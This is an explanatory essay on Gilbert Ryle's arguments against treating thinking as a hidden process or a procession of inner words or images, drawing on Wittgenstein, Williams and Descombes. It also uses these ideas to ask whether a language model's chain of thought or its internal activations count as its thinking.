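# Is thinking a stream of inner words or images? Ryle's argument and the reasoning of language models

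## What did Ryle mean by the ghost in the machine?

Philosophers of mind have long asked what thinking consists of. Suppose a person sits silently over a chess problem for ten minutes and then announces the winning move. We might say that her thinking was whatever went through her head, perhaps pictures of the board or a muttered "if the knight goes there". Now suppose somebody types a mathematics problem into a language model (a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text), and the model prints three pages of working before its answer. We might say that those pages were its thinking. In both cases, somebody is likely to object that the real thinking went on out of sight, behind the words or images.

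Gilbert Ryle (1900–1976), a British philosopher, thought that answers of this kind were mistaken. He was writing about people, long before language models existed. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked a picture of the mind that he called "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". He admitted that he meant the nickname to be abusive. The machine is the human body, and the ghost is the mind as this picture describes it, an invisible thing that lives in the body and operates it.

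### The official doctrine

Ryle also calls this picture, more soberly, the official doctrine. He writes that it comes chiefly from René Descartes, the seventeenth-century French philosopher, though he adds that Descartes was in part restating older theology in the new language of Galileo's physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* divides the doctrine into claims about what minds are, how anyone knows them, and what mental words mean.

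The doctrine holds that every human being has both a body and a mind. The body is in space, obeys mechanical laws, and can be observed by anyone, while the mind is in time but not in space, is not subject to those laws, and can be observed only by its owner. Each person therefore lives through two histories side by side, one public and one private. This causes a problem because the two histories have to affect each other. When I decide to raise my arm, it goes up, but the step from the decision to the movement belongs to neither history, so neither introspection nor laboratory experiments could reveal it.

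On this view, a person knows directly at least some of what happens in their own mind and cannot be wrong about it. Ryle notes that Freud's evidence of impulses that people sincerely disavow had weakened this claim, and that its defenders kept it for normal cases. Other people can only guess what is happening in that person's mind from what the body does, and they cannot check the guess.

The claim about words follows from the other two. Words such as "knows", "hopes" and "intends" must name either episodes in a person's private history or tendencies for such episodes to occur. A teacher who says that a pupil has understood fractions would then be reporting something she could never witness.

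The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, points out that Ryle's book has no footnotes, quotes no living thinker, and mentions only one twentieth-century figure, Freud. Dennett thinks Ryle left his targets anonymous on purpose, because he was after mistakes that lie just under the surface of reflective thought, which everyone scoffs at once they are pointed out but few people avoid. That seems a fair defence, but the anonymity makes it hard for a reader to check whether any particular philosopher held the whole doctrine.

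### Category mistakes

According to Ryle, the doctrine is one big category mistake. Someone makes a category mistake when they treat a thing as if it belonged to the wrong logical type. Ryle's example is a foreigner visiting Oxford, whose hosts show her the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices. At the end she asks where the University is. In Philosophy Talk's *Gilbert Ryle and the Map of the Mind* (2025), a radio discussion, the philosopher Michael Kremer explains that the University is the way all these things are organised, not another thing like the colleges.

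Another of Ryle's examples comes closer to his view of minds. A newcomer to cricket sees who bowls, who bats and who keeps wicket, and asks whose job it is to supply the famous team-spirit. But team-spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do the jobs they already have, so a man who bowls keenly is not doing a second thing in addition to bowling.

Someone who believes that the Average Taxpayer is a fellow citizen, but never meets him, may come to think of him as an elusive, insubstantial man who is everywhere and nowhere. Ryle thinks that a similar mistake produced the ghost in the machine. In his account, Descartes accepted as a scientist that mechanics covers everything in space, but as a religious man he could not accept that people are merely elaborate clockwork. He therefore took mental words to name non-mechanical causes, which he described by denying what he would have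 said of bodies: they are not in space, they are not motions, and nobody else can observe them. The mind became a second engine inside the body, described only in negative terms.

A rough test for such mistakes is whether two things can be counted together. A shopper can say that she bought a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but not that she also bought a pair of gloves. Ryle thinks "there are bodies and there are minds" fails in the same way when it is meant as a count of what exists. He accepts that mental processes occur, and gives long division and making a joke as examples, but he objects to treating them as a further set of events alongside the physical ones. He also rejects the claim that only matter exists, because he thinks asking whether the world contains minds or only bodies is like asking whether the shopper bought two gloves or a pair.

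The story of the University shows what a category mistake looks like, but it doesn't prove anything about minds. Someone could accept the story and still hold that the mind is an extra item. Ryle knew this, and set out to show that the official doctrine has absurd consequences.

### The objection from other people

Ryle argues that if mental words named hidden events, then anyone who called a neighbour careful or silly, or said that she was working something out, would be reporting on events he could never inspect. He could not even learn which behaviour goes with which hidden event, because he could observe the two together only in himself. The people we class as idiots might be perfectly rational inside, and some of those we class as sane might be idiots. Nobody could tell a man from a robot. The speaker could not even be sure of his own sanity, because judging it requires comparing himself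 with other people. Yet teachers, magistrates, parents and non-commissioned officers use these words every day, get them right most of the time, and know how to correct their mistakes. So the standards they use must depend on something they can observe.

Philosophers came to ask how persons differ from machines because everybody could already tell sensible conduct from silly conduct. They proposed the hidden cause later to explain this distinction, so people cannot have been relying on it to tell the two apart.

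The obvious reply to this objection is that we often recognise something we cannot see by its signs. People could pick out a fever long before anyone knew about bacteria. Perhaps a mental word likewise refers to a hidden event, and the behaviour is only how we tell that it has happened. Many of Ryle's successors took roughly this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Armstrong, Putnam and Fodor among those who agreed that he had found an important connection between mental words and behaviour, but thought that he had misconstrued it. The later theories replaced his conceptual link with a causal one, in which an inner state produces the behaviour.

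The reply works much better for events in the brain than for events in Descartes' mind, because a doctor can eventually look at the bacteria, whereas nobody could ever look into another person's Cartesian mind. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Ryle as attacking the supposed processes for being hidden as well as ghostly, so his objection also applies to the theories that replaced Descartes'. Most speakers know nothing about computations or neural events, so a theory on which mental words name them makes our everyday competence just as mysterious. This is a convincing reading of Ryle, but the argument seems to prove less than he wanted. It shows that we can truly say somebody is thinking without first finding a hidden event, but not that no such event exists.

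Some of Ryle's contemporaries also felt that he had gone too far. Dennett quotes A. J. Ayer, who judged in 1970 that Ryle had greatly reduced the empire of the mind but that the ghost still walked. He also quotes J. L. Austin, who complained in a 1950 review that Ryle had persuaded himself that private episodes "simply do not occur at all", when he could have denied only that they are mysterious causes.

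### Images and words

Austin's complaint matters especially for thinking, because things surely do go through the silent chess player's head. Two old traditions hold that these things are her thinking.

One of these traditions treats thinking as a series of images. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, divided what comes before the mind into impressions and ideas, which Ryle glosses as sensations and images. Ideas are later, usually fainter copies of impressions. If we think with such ideas, then thinking about Paris is having faint copies of past Parisian sights and sounds come up one after another. The other tradition treats thinking as a series of words and goes back to Plato, who said that in thinking the soul is talking to itself. Psychologists now speak of mental imagery, which is picturing or hearing something "in the mind" when it is not present to the senses, and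 of inner speech, the experience of silently talking to oneself. We can use "the procession view" for the claim that thinking is identical with a sequence of such images or such words.

Ryle accepts that much of our ordinary thinking is silent talk to ourselves, usually accompanied by mental images. But he denies that the silence is essential to thinking. Children have to learn to talk aloud before they can talk to themselves silently, so keeping one's thoughts to oneself is a skill that comes later. A boy who does his sums aloud or on paper is calculating just as much as one who does them in his head.

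Someone who rejects the dogma of the ghost can still accept the procession view, because the dogma is about what kind of thing a mind is and who can inspect it, while the procession view is about what thinking consists of. Ryle reports that Thomas Hobbes accepted that human nature differs from clockwork only in complexity. A follower of Hobbes could add that the clockwork runs on pictures or silent sentences, each of them an event in the brain. Conversely, a believer in immaterial souls could hold that the soul thinks without pictures or silent sentences.

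Accepting that images and inner words are private does not commit us to the ghost either. Ryle accepts that only I can tell you about a tune running in my head, but I could have hummed it aloud. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following a suggestion of Ayer's, calls this an "honest ghost", because the privacy of some episodes does not mean that all of them are private, so it remains possible to know other minds. Showing that the procession view is false therefore requires separate arguments, and Ryle had several.

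### Three things that "thinking" can mean

Before anyone can judge those arguments it helps to settle which sort of thinking they are about, since the English verb does several jobs. It can mean believing, as in "she thinks the ice is thin". In this sense, Ryle observes, a person can think a great number of silly things while doing very little thinking. It can also describe how someone acts. A pianist may be thinking hard what she is doing, and yet, if you asked her afterwards what conclusions she had drawn, she might fairly answer that there were none, because she had been applying her mind to the playing. Then there is pondering, which is what the chess player was up to: a piece of work that takes time, that a visitor can interrupt, and that may be careless or come to nothing. (The results of pondering go by the name of "thoughts" too, which adds to the muddle. A result can be true or fallacious.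 The work that led to it can be long or tiring.)

An occurrence happens at a particular time, whereas a disposition is a standing readiness to act or respond in certain ways in certain circumstances. Being a cigarette-smoker and knowing French are both dispositions. A smoker need not be smoking now, and a woman who knows French still knows it while she is asleep. It would be odd to say that she knew it for two minutes, stopped, and then started again.

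Some dispositions show themselves in only one way, and others in any number of ways. A solicitor, for example, drafts wills, defends clients and witnesses signatures. Someone who insisted that there must also be a single activity of "solicitoring", but never saw a solicitor doing it, would have to conclude that solicitors did it in secret. Ryle thinks that theorists have made the same mistake about believing and knowing. They looked for one inner act, could not see it, and concluded that it was hidden from everyone's view.

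In a newer illustration from Dennett, a bank tells a customer that his account is overdrawn, and he concludes that somewhere in the building there is a container of negative money with his name on it. The bank's message actually summarises which payments the bank will honour, what it will charge, and how much cash its machines will dispense. A financial genius could know nothing about the machinery that keeps track of this. Dennett adds that the comparison is imperfect, because a bank can specify its dispositions exactly, and the law requires it to, whereas Ryle never supposed that anyone could do the same for vanity or wit.

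Believing that the ice is thin is a disposition in this sense. The believer skates warily, warns other people, shudders, and objects when somebody says the ice is safe. She may also tell herself silently that it is thin, but that is only one of the ways she shows the belief. Pondering, by contrast, is an occurrence. The pianist's sort of thinking is harder to classify, and Ryle calls statements about it "mongrel categorical". If we say that a bird flying south is migrating, we report its flight and also say something about what it can be expected to do, but the bird is doing only one thing. In the same way, a man who drives carefully is driving and is ready for the child who may run into the road, but taking care is not a second activity that he does alongside the driving.

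The procession view fails as an account of belief, because people still believe that the earth is round during dreamless sleep. It does not look promising for the pianist either. It has real appeal as an account of pondering, where the notion of a disposition helps least, since pondering is plainly something that goes on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle became dissatisfied that the book had left out the kind of thinking in which there may be no performance for anyone to witness, and he spent much of his later work on it.

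### How a language model produces its pages

The model in the opening scene works on tokens, each a word or part of a word. Software splits the user's question into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. The network then puts these lists through many layers of arithmetic, using settings that were fixed during training. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. At the end, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text, and runs the process again on the longer text. Three printed pages take about two thousand rounds. The activations never appear on the user's screen, but engineers with access to the network can record them.

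A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Each token becomes part of the input for every later token, so early steps in the working can affect the answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write a long chain of thought first, usually by giving it problems and rewarding attempts that end in a correct answer. Rewarding the answer does not by itself require the working to describe what led the network there. A user looking for the model's thinking could look in the chain of thought or in the activations. The chain of thought resembles Plato's dialogue of the soul with itself, except that others can read it. The activations seem more like the process behind the text, but they fit Ryle's idea of a ghost poorly, because they are physical, mechanical and open to anyone with the right equipment.

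## Why did Ryle deny that thinking is a procession of images or words?

Ryle (1968) began *Thinking and Reflecting* by observing that it had once been fashionable to identify thinking with processions of images, and that it was now fashionable to identify it with processions of "bits of French or English". He allowed that the processions might be more or less organised. Something like Plato's inner talk had replaced Hume's images, but Ryle objected to the assumption both theories shared, that thinking consists of a series of items of the right kind.

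By then he had worked on the subject for most of two decades. As Tanney (2014) recounts in *A Peg for Some Thoughts*, he took it up in earnest the year after *The Concept of Mind* came out. He published "Thinking and Language" in 1951 and "A Puzzling Element in the Notion of Thinking", reprinted in his *Collected Essays 1929-1968* (2009), in 1958. He planned a book but never finished it, and the collection *On Thinking* was published in 1979, after his death. When Bryan Magee asked him about the book on BBC radio, he said he had collected a hat, a cap, a mackintosh, a scarf and a few other things, but had not yet found a peg to hang them on. A reader can draw four arguments against the procession view from this later work, though Ryle doesn't seem to have presented them as a set.

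Ryle's arguments are about pondering. Sibley (1970), in *Ryle and thinking*, notes that most of Ryle's papers on thinking deal with "pondering, musing and calculating" and leave aside thinking that something is the case. So the arguments don't cover beliefs a person holds even while asleep, such as the belief that the earth is round.

### Saying the words without thinking

Ryle's stock example of somebody pondering is Rodin's statue *Le Penseur*, a seated man with his chin in his hand. If the man is composing a tune, he might hum a few notes, aloud or in his head. In a review of *On Thinking* in the London Review of Books, Bernard Williams quotes Ryle's remark that the man hums these notes "composingly", but might by chance have hummed the same ones "gramophonically", with his mind on something else.

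Ryle argued that thinking is not the same thing as a certain series of notes, images or words, because people can go through any such series without doing the thinking in question, as they do when they recite. If the two were the same, the thinking would go on whenever the series did.

A sum shows this more clearly than a tune. Three people might each produce the sentence "seventeen and eighteen make thirty-five". An actor playing a schoolboy says it because it is in his script. A typist copies it from a manuscript. A carpenter who needs a seventeen-inch shelf and an eighteen-inch shelf mutters it while he works out how long a plank to buy. The words are the same, and if all three say them silently, their inner voices may sound the same too, but only the carpenter is calculating.

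The difference shows in what would count as a mistake. Suppose the script and the manuscript both had "thirty-six". The actor would be right to say it and the typist to type it, but the carpenter would have got his sum wrong. Or suppose the second shelf turns out to be nineteen inches. The carpenter can work out the new total, but the actor can't do so from his script.

The actor may be thinking hard about how a bored schoolboy would say the line, but the argument requires only that he isn't adding.

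Organisation doesn't distinguish the carpenter's words from the actor's either. The script might contain a page of long division, in which each line follows from the one before, and the actor could deliver it perfectly.

A defender of the procession view does better to appeal to causes. The carpenter says "thirty-five" because he has just added seven to eight and carried the one, whereas the actor says it because he has learned his lines. Perhaps thinking is a series in which the earlier items produce the later ones in the right way. The example doesn't rule this out, because the actor's series is not of that kind. (Philosophers have since developed a theory like this, in which the items are unspoken sentences in the brain, but it faces a separate argument of Ryle's about regress.) On this view, though, the defender can no longer tell us what the carpenter's thinking was by listing the words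 that went through his head, since the actor could supply the same list.

### Wittgenstein's blunt pen

If the carpenter has the same words as the actor, it might seem that a silent process accompanies the carpenter's words and makes them thoughtful. Ludwig Wittgenstein, an Austrian philosopher and friend of Ryle's, examined this idea in *Philosophical Investigations*. He asks the reader to say "Yes, this pen is blunt. Oh well, it'll do", first with thought and then without it, and finally to think the thought without the words.

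Most of us can say the sentence thoughtfully, and can say it with our minds elsewhere, but it is hard to know how to begin on the last instruction. If thinking accompanied speech as a piano accompanies a song, we should be able to stop the words and keep the thinking. Wittgenstein does describe something a person might do without the words. While writing, she tests the point of her pen, makes a face, and carries on with a gesture of resignation. An onlooker could fairly say she had thought that the pen would do. But these actions were not going on silently alongside the sentence when she said it thoughtfully. Wittgenstein compares speech with and without thought to playing a piece of music with and without thought. This is close to Ryle's example of the pianist, who applies her mind to her playing without doing anything else.

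The carpenter's numbers come from Wittgenstein, who also discusses sums. If we ask what happens when somebody does a sum in his head, the answer may be that he first adds 17 and 18 and then subtracts 39. Wittgenstein says that this does not explain what we call doing sums in the head. The actor could give the same answer if it were in the script. Wittgenstein also doubts that watching ourselves closely while we think would help. He compares this to trying to find out what "mate" means by closely watching the last move of a chess game without knowing how to play. We might see a rook slide up the board, but the same move in a different position would not be mate.

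According to Wittgenstein, our criterion for saying that someone is talking to himself is what he tells us and the rest of his behaviour. We say it only of someone who can speak in the ordinary sense, not of a parrot or a gramophone.

The blunt pen is a good test of whether thinking is a separate thing that we do, but it seems weaker against a process that we cannot start at will. Digestion is a real process, though nobody can digest to order on an empty stomach. Some event in the brain might likewise occur whenever a person speaks with thought, and never when she rattles the words off, even though she could not produce it by itself. Wittgenstein could accept this, because he says that he is analysing the concept of thinking and not the phenomenon. He doubts that anyone learned what "saying it to oneself" means by having a teacher point to a process in the larynx or the brain. He is therefore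 explaining what the carpenter's neighbours mean when they say he is calculating, which leaves open what a neurologist would find in the carpenter's head.

### Toy bricks and symphonies

Reciting words is not enough for thinking, and Ryle held that it is not necessary either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several of his examples. An architect can think out a plan by moving toy bricks, and a sculptor can plan a marble statue by modelling plasticine. Either may have more work to do before he can put the plan into words. Mozart's thinking resulted in something that musicians can play but nobody can state. A symphony cannot be translated, and it would be absurd to look for evidence against it. Cézanne could make mistakes on a canvas, but not the kind a historian makes by getting a date wrong.

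Ryle argues that an architect shifting his bricks may be thinking without any words in mind, so thinking is not always a procession of words.

The carpenter can add up his shelves aloud without picturing anything. The architect may picture the finished house, and Mozart may have heard the music in his head, but one reason the architect uses bricks is that they save him from having to picture everything. A believer in images could widen the theory to include words, notes and bricks, but little of the theory would be left, because almost any activity is a series of something. The widened theory also has the same problem as in the actor example, since a toddler might happen to push the same bricks into the same positions.

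Ryle relies on our readiness to say that an architect who moves the bricks, steps back, frowns and moves them again is thinking, without first asking about his inner speech. He does not show that the architect isn't talking to himself. His example is enough for a point about what the word "thinking" covers, but we need experiments to find out how much people do without words or images. Wittgenstein similarly describes someone who takes a measurement in the middle of a train of thought and says nothing to himself while he measures. If he were a carpenter building shelves, it would be odd for him to say that he stopped thinking about them each time he picked up the tape.

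Wittgenstein offers an account of sudden thoughts that doesn't require words going by too quickly to notice. He suggests that we can see a whole thought in a flash in the sense in which we can make a note of it in a few words or pencilled dashes. He compares the flash to an algebraic formula, and the spelled-out thought to the numbers that somebody works out from it. A student who has learned to use the formula *n*² can be certain that she could give its values up to ten without first running through 1, 4, 9 and 16 at high speed. Ryle made a similar complaint in a 1956 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. A practised reader sees a misprint at once, so theorists who insist that thinking must lie behind this have to suppose a piece of thinking that takes no time.

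Wittgenstein was warier of wordless thoughts that leave no trace. The American psychologist William James had quoted a Mr Ballard, who was deaf and could not speak as a child, and who recalled asking himself how the world came into being before he had any language. Wittgenstein wanted to ask whether Ballard was sure that this was the correct translation of his wordless thought into words. The architect's case does not raise this difficulty, because anyone can see his bricks on the table.

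### Photographing a mammal

Ryle thought that "What does thinking consist of?" was a bad question. When we start to theorise about thinking, he wrote in 1951, "we naturally hanker to follow the chemist's example" and to say what the ingredients are and how they combine (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This approach may suit digesting or apple-picking, but it does not suit working. A farmer ploughing, a teacher marking essays and a night watchman sitting in a chair are all working, but they share no movement or material that makes what they do work. Ryle held that thinking has no common ingredient either. Even inferring is not common to every case. Multiplying is thinking, but the product is not a conclusion, and a slip in the multiplication is not a fallacy.

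Ryle argued that the procession view requires some kind of ingredient that occurs in all thinking and makes it thinking. But "thinking", he held, is like "working" in that it covers many activities that share no such ingredient. He concluded that the view is mistaken, whether the ingredient is supposed to be images, words or anything else.

Ryle told a story, repeated in Khashaba's *WHERE IS I?* (2006), about how people come to expect an ingredient in thinking. A boy at the zoo follows a signpost marked "Mammals" and photographs a lion, a wolf and an otter, but he looks in vain for a mammal. He also sees notices marked "Danger" and cannot get a photograph of Danger. The boy photographed three mammals without realising it, but Danger is a harder case because it isn't an animal of any sort. Ryle says that thinking, like danger, is of "too High an Order" for the kind of description we try to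 give it. When we say that the ice on a pond is dangerous, we are saying what may happen to people who walk on it, and no close-up of the ice will show this as one more thing in the picture.

This seems to be the least secure of the four arguments. Ryle compares thinking with working, but he doesn't prove that thinking is like working and unlike digesting. People could tell gold from other metals long before chemists found out what all gold has in common, and somebody might hope for a similar discovery about thinking. A list of very different cases cannot rule that out. But anyone who claims to have found the common ingredient has to explain how such different cases share it, and the examples of the architect and the actor make images and words look like poor candidates.

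Tanney thinks that Ryle's more prominent commentators, including Sibley, have misread him as offering a traditional philosophical account of thinking, which they then find inadequate. She finds no particular organizing theme in the papers, so she supplies her own and uses it to show how similar Ryle's observations are to the later Wittgenstein's. If she is right that Ryle was not offering a traditional account, it is no objection that he gives no alternative list of the ingredients of thinking. A reader can still fairly complain that it is hard to tell when a survey has covered enough cases.

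### Words on approval

Ryle accepted that the words in a thinker's head have a use. In a 1971 passage on the "crude stuff of thinking", quoted in the online collection The Mind is a Metaphor, he argues that thinking has to consist of the ordinary vehicles people use every day to teach one another things, rather than the impalpable ideas and intuitions that Cartesians favour. It does not matter to Ryle whether the man on the rock draws his diagrams on paper or only visualises them, or whether he speaks his questions aloud, mutters them, or merely imagines muttering them. The man is putting the questions to himself "on appro", British shop slang for "on approval", which meant that a customer could take a hat home and return it if it did not suit her.

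Ryle's argument starts from the idea that someone expresses a thought when he has reached a view and says what it is. Someone still pondering a question has not reached a view, and he says things to himself to find out whether they will lead him to one. So his words cannot yet express the thought he is looking for. The chess player who mutters "if the knight goes there" isn't announcing a decision. His words are material he is working on, as the plasticine is for the sculptor.

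Das (2011) explains in *The Concept of Thinking* that, for Ryle, this activity ends in a thought, and to have the thought is to be prepared for some performance. The chess player muttering about the knight is ready to make her move, and no doubt to defend it, only once she has found it.

Wittgenstein made a similar point about writing a letter. We say that the writer is trying to find the right expression for his thoughts, as though he already had them and only needed to translate them. Wittgenstein grants that this account fits some cases better than others. But the writer may also surrender to a mood until the words come, or try to describe a picture that came to mind. In those cases it is hard to say what the thought consisted in before he had the words for it.

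Ryle's point counts against the idea that in inner speech we read out thoughts that are already complete. It also counts against the idea that thinking is a procession of words, because a list of someone's words leaves out whether she was asserting them, doubting them or just seeing how they sounded. But his point cannot be true of every word we say to ourselves while pondering. When the carpenter gets to "thirty-five", he is sure of it and goes straight on to work out what the plank will cost. His "thirty-five" expresses a finished thought, even though he has not finished thinking about the shelves. Much reasoning is like this, because we have to start from things we take to be settled.

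### Does anyone think in English?

According to Williams, Ryle concluded from such cases that it makes no sense to say, or to deny, that somebody thinks in English, in French, or in words at all. The only argument Williams could find for this was that someone whose job is to choose words, such as an orator preparing a speech or a translator looking for a rendering, thinks *about* the words she is considering, not *in* them. Williams replied that no general conclusion follows, because she may be thinking about those words in other words.

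He seems to be right. A translator who cannot decide between "dusk" and "twilight" might mutter "too pretty". She is using the word "pretty" to reject "twilight", without considering whether "pretty" is the right word. Ryle could answer that "too pretty" is also only being tried out. Sometimes it will be, but if she had to judge the wording of every verdict before accepting it, she would never finish the line. Ryle would also have to forbid an everyday use of the phrase. A woman who grew up in Warsaw and now lives in Leeds may say that she still does her sums in Polish, and her husband may have heard her doing it.

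The claim is also hard to reconcile with Ryle's own earlier writing. In *The Concept of Mind*, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described "the technical trick of conducting our thinking in auditory word-images", and he evidently thought this description made sense.

Williams thought there was probably some truth in what Ryle said, but he did not say what it was. One guess is that the word "in" suggests packaging. If two people can think the same thing, one in English and one in French, we may suppose there is a Meaning that belongs to neither language and that each sentence carries like a cargo. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle called people who believe this Duplicationists, and challenged them to produce even one such cargo without a sentence to carry it. He preferred to compare a word with a penny. A penny is more than a metal disc, because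 we can buy things with it, but a man with a penny in his pocket does not have both a disc and some purchasing power there. Similarly, a word is more than a noise, because people who have learned it can use it to inform, calculate or solve an anagram, but that does not make it a noise with a second, silent thing attached.

That is a sensible view, but it gives us no reason to stop saying that people think in English. Wittgenstein held much the same view about meanings, and he was still happy to say that he thought in language. He said that when he did so, no "meanings" went through his mind in addition to the words.

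### A signature on a treaty

The examples of the actor and the architect refute the procession view as a general theory, at least in the simple form that leaves out causes, because the same words can occur with or without thinking, and thinking can occur without words. But they do not show that someone who thinks in words must always be doing something else as well.

Ryle illustrated this in 1968 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A statesman signs his surname to a peace treaty. Signing a surname is not generally the same as ending a war, since he signs letters every day and some wars end without a signature. But on this occasion he ends the war by writing the seven letters of his name, with no further task to perform. Ryle says that he is doing much more than inscribe seven letters, but is not doing any more things.

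The carpenter may be in the same position. Perhaps he did nothing in that half-minute except mutter some numbers, yet was still calculating. If so, a person who says that his thinking was just the muttering has left out his purpose, which was to find out how long a plank to buy, and not a second activity. Ryle came to treat including the purpose as what makes a description of an action thick rather than thin. He complained that slogans such as "Thought is Language" obliterate the thinker's purpose, and that nobody can restore it by adding "and Something Else as Well".

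## What did Ryle say a thinker is doing?

Ryle kept returning to Rodin's statue *The Thinker* because the man it depicts isn't doing anything a visitor can watch. Bernard Williams, in the London Review of Books, granted that *The Concept of Mind* had effectively attacked the idea that silent reflection guides all intelligent action, but objected that Ryle had given no account of silent reflection itself and had left little room for it.

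In his later papers, Ryle wanted to describe the man without making either of two "Category-howlers", one Cartesian and the other behaviourist (behaviourism is roughly the view that talk about minds is really talk about behaviour). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we are tempted into both when we assume that thinking must be either an inner process or a movement of the muscles. If we notice that the man isn't moving his muscles, we make the Cartesian mistake of concluding that his thinking is an inner process. If we decide that there are no inner processes, we make the behaviourist mistake of concluding that his thinking is some movement of his muscles.

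Vincent Descombes (2002), in *A confusion of tongues*, puts the difficulty in terms of grammar. When a tennis player concentrates on her game, playing is what she does and thinking is how she does it, so we could report her thinking with an adverb. *Le Penseur* isn't playing anything. Thinking seems to be the main thing he is doing, and so to need a verb of its own. Ryle answered that "pondering" works as an adverb even here, and that the puzzle comes from forgetting to ask which verb it goes with. He explained this with a story about some boys winking.

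### The boys who wink

In "The Thinking of Thoughts: What is 'Le Penseur' Doing?" (1968), Ryle imagines two boys who each rapidly contract the lids of their right eyes. One has a twitch, and the other is winking to send a friend a secret signal. Geertz, whose essay *Thick Description* made the example famous among anthropologists, remarks that the twitch and the wink would look the same on camera, even though the difference between them matters a great deal.

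"His eyelid contracted" is a thin description, and it is true of both boys. A thick description of the boy who winks will add that he did it in order to signal to his accomplice, by a code the two of them had agreed, without the others catching on. Each addition brings a new way to fail. He might catch the wrong boy's eye, or the accomplice might have forgotten the code, or the teacher might notice. The boy with the twitch can't fail in any of these ways, since he isn't attempting anything. (It is tempting to call the twitch itself the thin description, but the twitch is an event. The thin description is a sentence that fits both events.)

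Ryle then adds a third boy, who copies the wink to make fun of the boy who gave it. His eyelid moves in the same way, but he has no accomplice and no message, and his joke would fail if somebody took the wink for a signal. Ryle also has this parodist practise alone before he performs. With nobody there to amuse, he is only preparing to make fun of the other boy. In Descombes's retelling there is also a boy who parodies the parodist, and the series could continue.

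Each of these descriptions contains the one below it. We can't explain what the boy is practising without mentioning a parody, the parody without mentioning a wink, or the wink without mentioning an eyelid. Ryle thought this dependence had nothing to do with how people happen to learn things. In another of his examples, a child who doesn't know what property is cannot know what theft is.

But the boy who practises is doing only one thing, which is moving his eyelid. Ryle compared a thick description to a club sandwich because it has several layers, but the boy's performance has only one. He contrasted the boy with a man who greets his aunt and pats her dog. That man is doing two things, since he could stop patting the dog and go on greeting the aunt. The boy can't keep his eyelid still and go on winking. Like the statesman who ends a war by signing his name, he does more than the thin description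 mentions without performing a second action.

Descombes thinks that Geertz changed Ryle's idea of thick description when he borrowed it. For Geertz, an anthropologist in the field adds his own interpretations to other people's and never reaches a thin description. For Ryle, a thick description is a thin one with further information added. If the boy only had a twitch, "he is signalling to his friend" is false, however well it fits the rest of our story about him. Ryle wanted to say what *Le Penseur* is doing in a way that could be true or false like that, not merely to offer a rewarding way of looking at him.

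### Obeying, hurrying and pondering

Ryle called "obey" an adverbial verb, meaning that we need another verb to know what the person actually did. An officer can't order a soldier simply to obey. He has to order something specific, such as lowering his arms. When the soldier lowers his arms on command, he obeys by lowering them, and obeying is not a second task. Hurrying through breakfast is likewise a single activity, which Ryle described with the phrase "he breakfasted hurriedly".

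Jackson (2019), in *Gilbert Ryle's adverbialism*, reads Ryle's whole philosophy of mind in this way. She says Ryle thought an action consists of bodily behaviour done in a certain manner, so a full report has to give both. "The comedian tripped" leaves out the manner, and "the dancer was graceful" leaves out what she did. Ryle's clown trips just as clumsy people do, with no extra movement of his legs, but he does it on purpose, after much rehearsal, where the children can see him and so as not to get hurt.

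If "pondering" is also an adverbial verb, then telling a visitor that *Le Penseur* is pondering is like telling her that the soldier is obeying. She can still ask what he is actually doing. He may be humming, or murmuring bits of geometry to himself. But if we tell her only that he is murmuring bits of geometry, we leave out what makes it pondering. Ryle's usual word for what is missing was "experimentally". The man says these things to himself to find out whether they will help him make progress.

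Suppose the man on the rock murmurs "let the two angles be equal". A student learning the proof might murmur the same words, and so might her teacher as he explains it. Ryle compared the student to someone following a lead, and the teacher to a pilot who takes others through a channel he knows. The man on the rock is like an explorer, because he doesn't know yet whether there is a channel. Ryle added that such a man isn't guiding himself, because he is still trying to find out whether his words would do as a guide.

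Ryle put exploring on a higher level than piloting, and piloting on a higher level than following. This ranking makes sense if we think of the boys. To understand the parody, we need to know what a wink is, and to understand what the explorer hopes to find out about his track, we need to know what it is for a track to guide someone. The ranking can't mean that exploring is always harder, since following a difficult proof may be more of a strain than finding an easy one.

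Thinking, like experimenting, can go well or badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle* compares it to fencing and skating, which also take a whole group of skills and can be given good, middling or bad marks. Even mistakes require some training. Ryle noted that infants in the cradle never miscalculate. But someone whose training already covers the case has nothing to explore. For example, a woman who knows her tables doesn't ponder seven times eight. So Ryle placed thinking between these two cases. In a late essay that Jackson quotes, he described it as engaging "partly trained wits in a partly fresh situation".

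### Nothing but words, or words and something else

Ryle named two opponents who would object to his account. The Reductionist says the man on the rock is only murmuring. The Duplicationist says he is murmuring and also doing a separate thing, which is thinking.

Ryle believed that the behaviourist and the Cartesian had each noticed something the other missed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his view, the behaviourist is right that we usually defend what we say about people's minds by pointing to things anyone can observe. But he counts too little as behaviour or as observable, as if an onlooker could see an eyelid contract but never a boy wink. The Cartesian is right that two people who make the same movements may differ in some important way, but he wrongly attributes the difference to a hidden cause.

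Ryle's example of a penny helps here too. A penny is more than a disc, but the difference isn't something invisible attached to it. If a forger made a disc that matched a real penny in every physical respect, it still wouldn't be a penny, and examining the disc wouldn't show us why. We would have to explain that the mint issues pennies, that shops accept them, and that people have learned to pay with them. Ryle's point was that this explanation requires a batch of subordinate clauses and can't be given by a simple adjective like "round" or "copper".

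He thought "experimentally" was also short for several clauses. To explain it, we have to say that the man murmurs this *in order to* find out *what* happens *when* he supposes the angles equal. The Reductionist and the Duplicationist had both looked for one simple ingredient that turns murmuring into thinking. When they couldn't find one, the Reductionist decided that nothing was missing, and the Duplicationist decided that it must be somewhere private.

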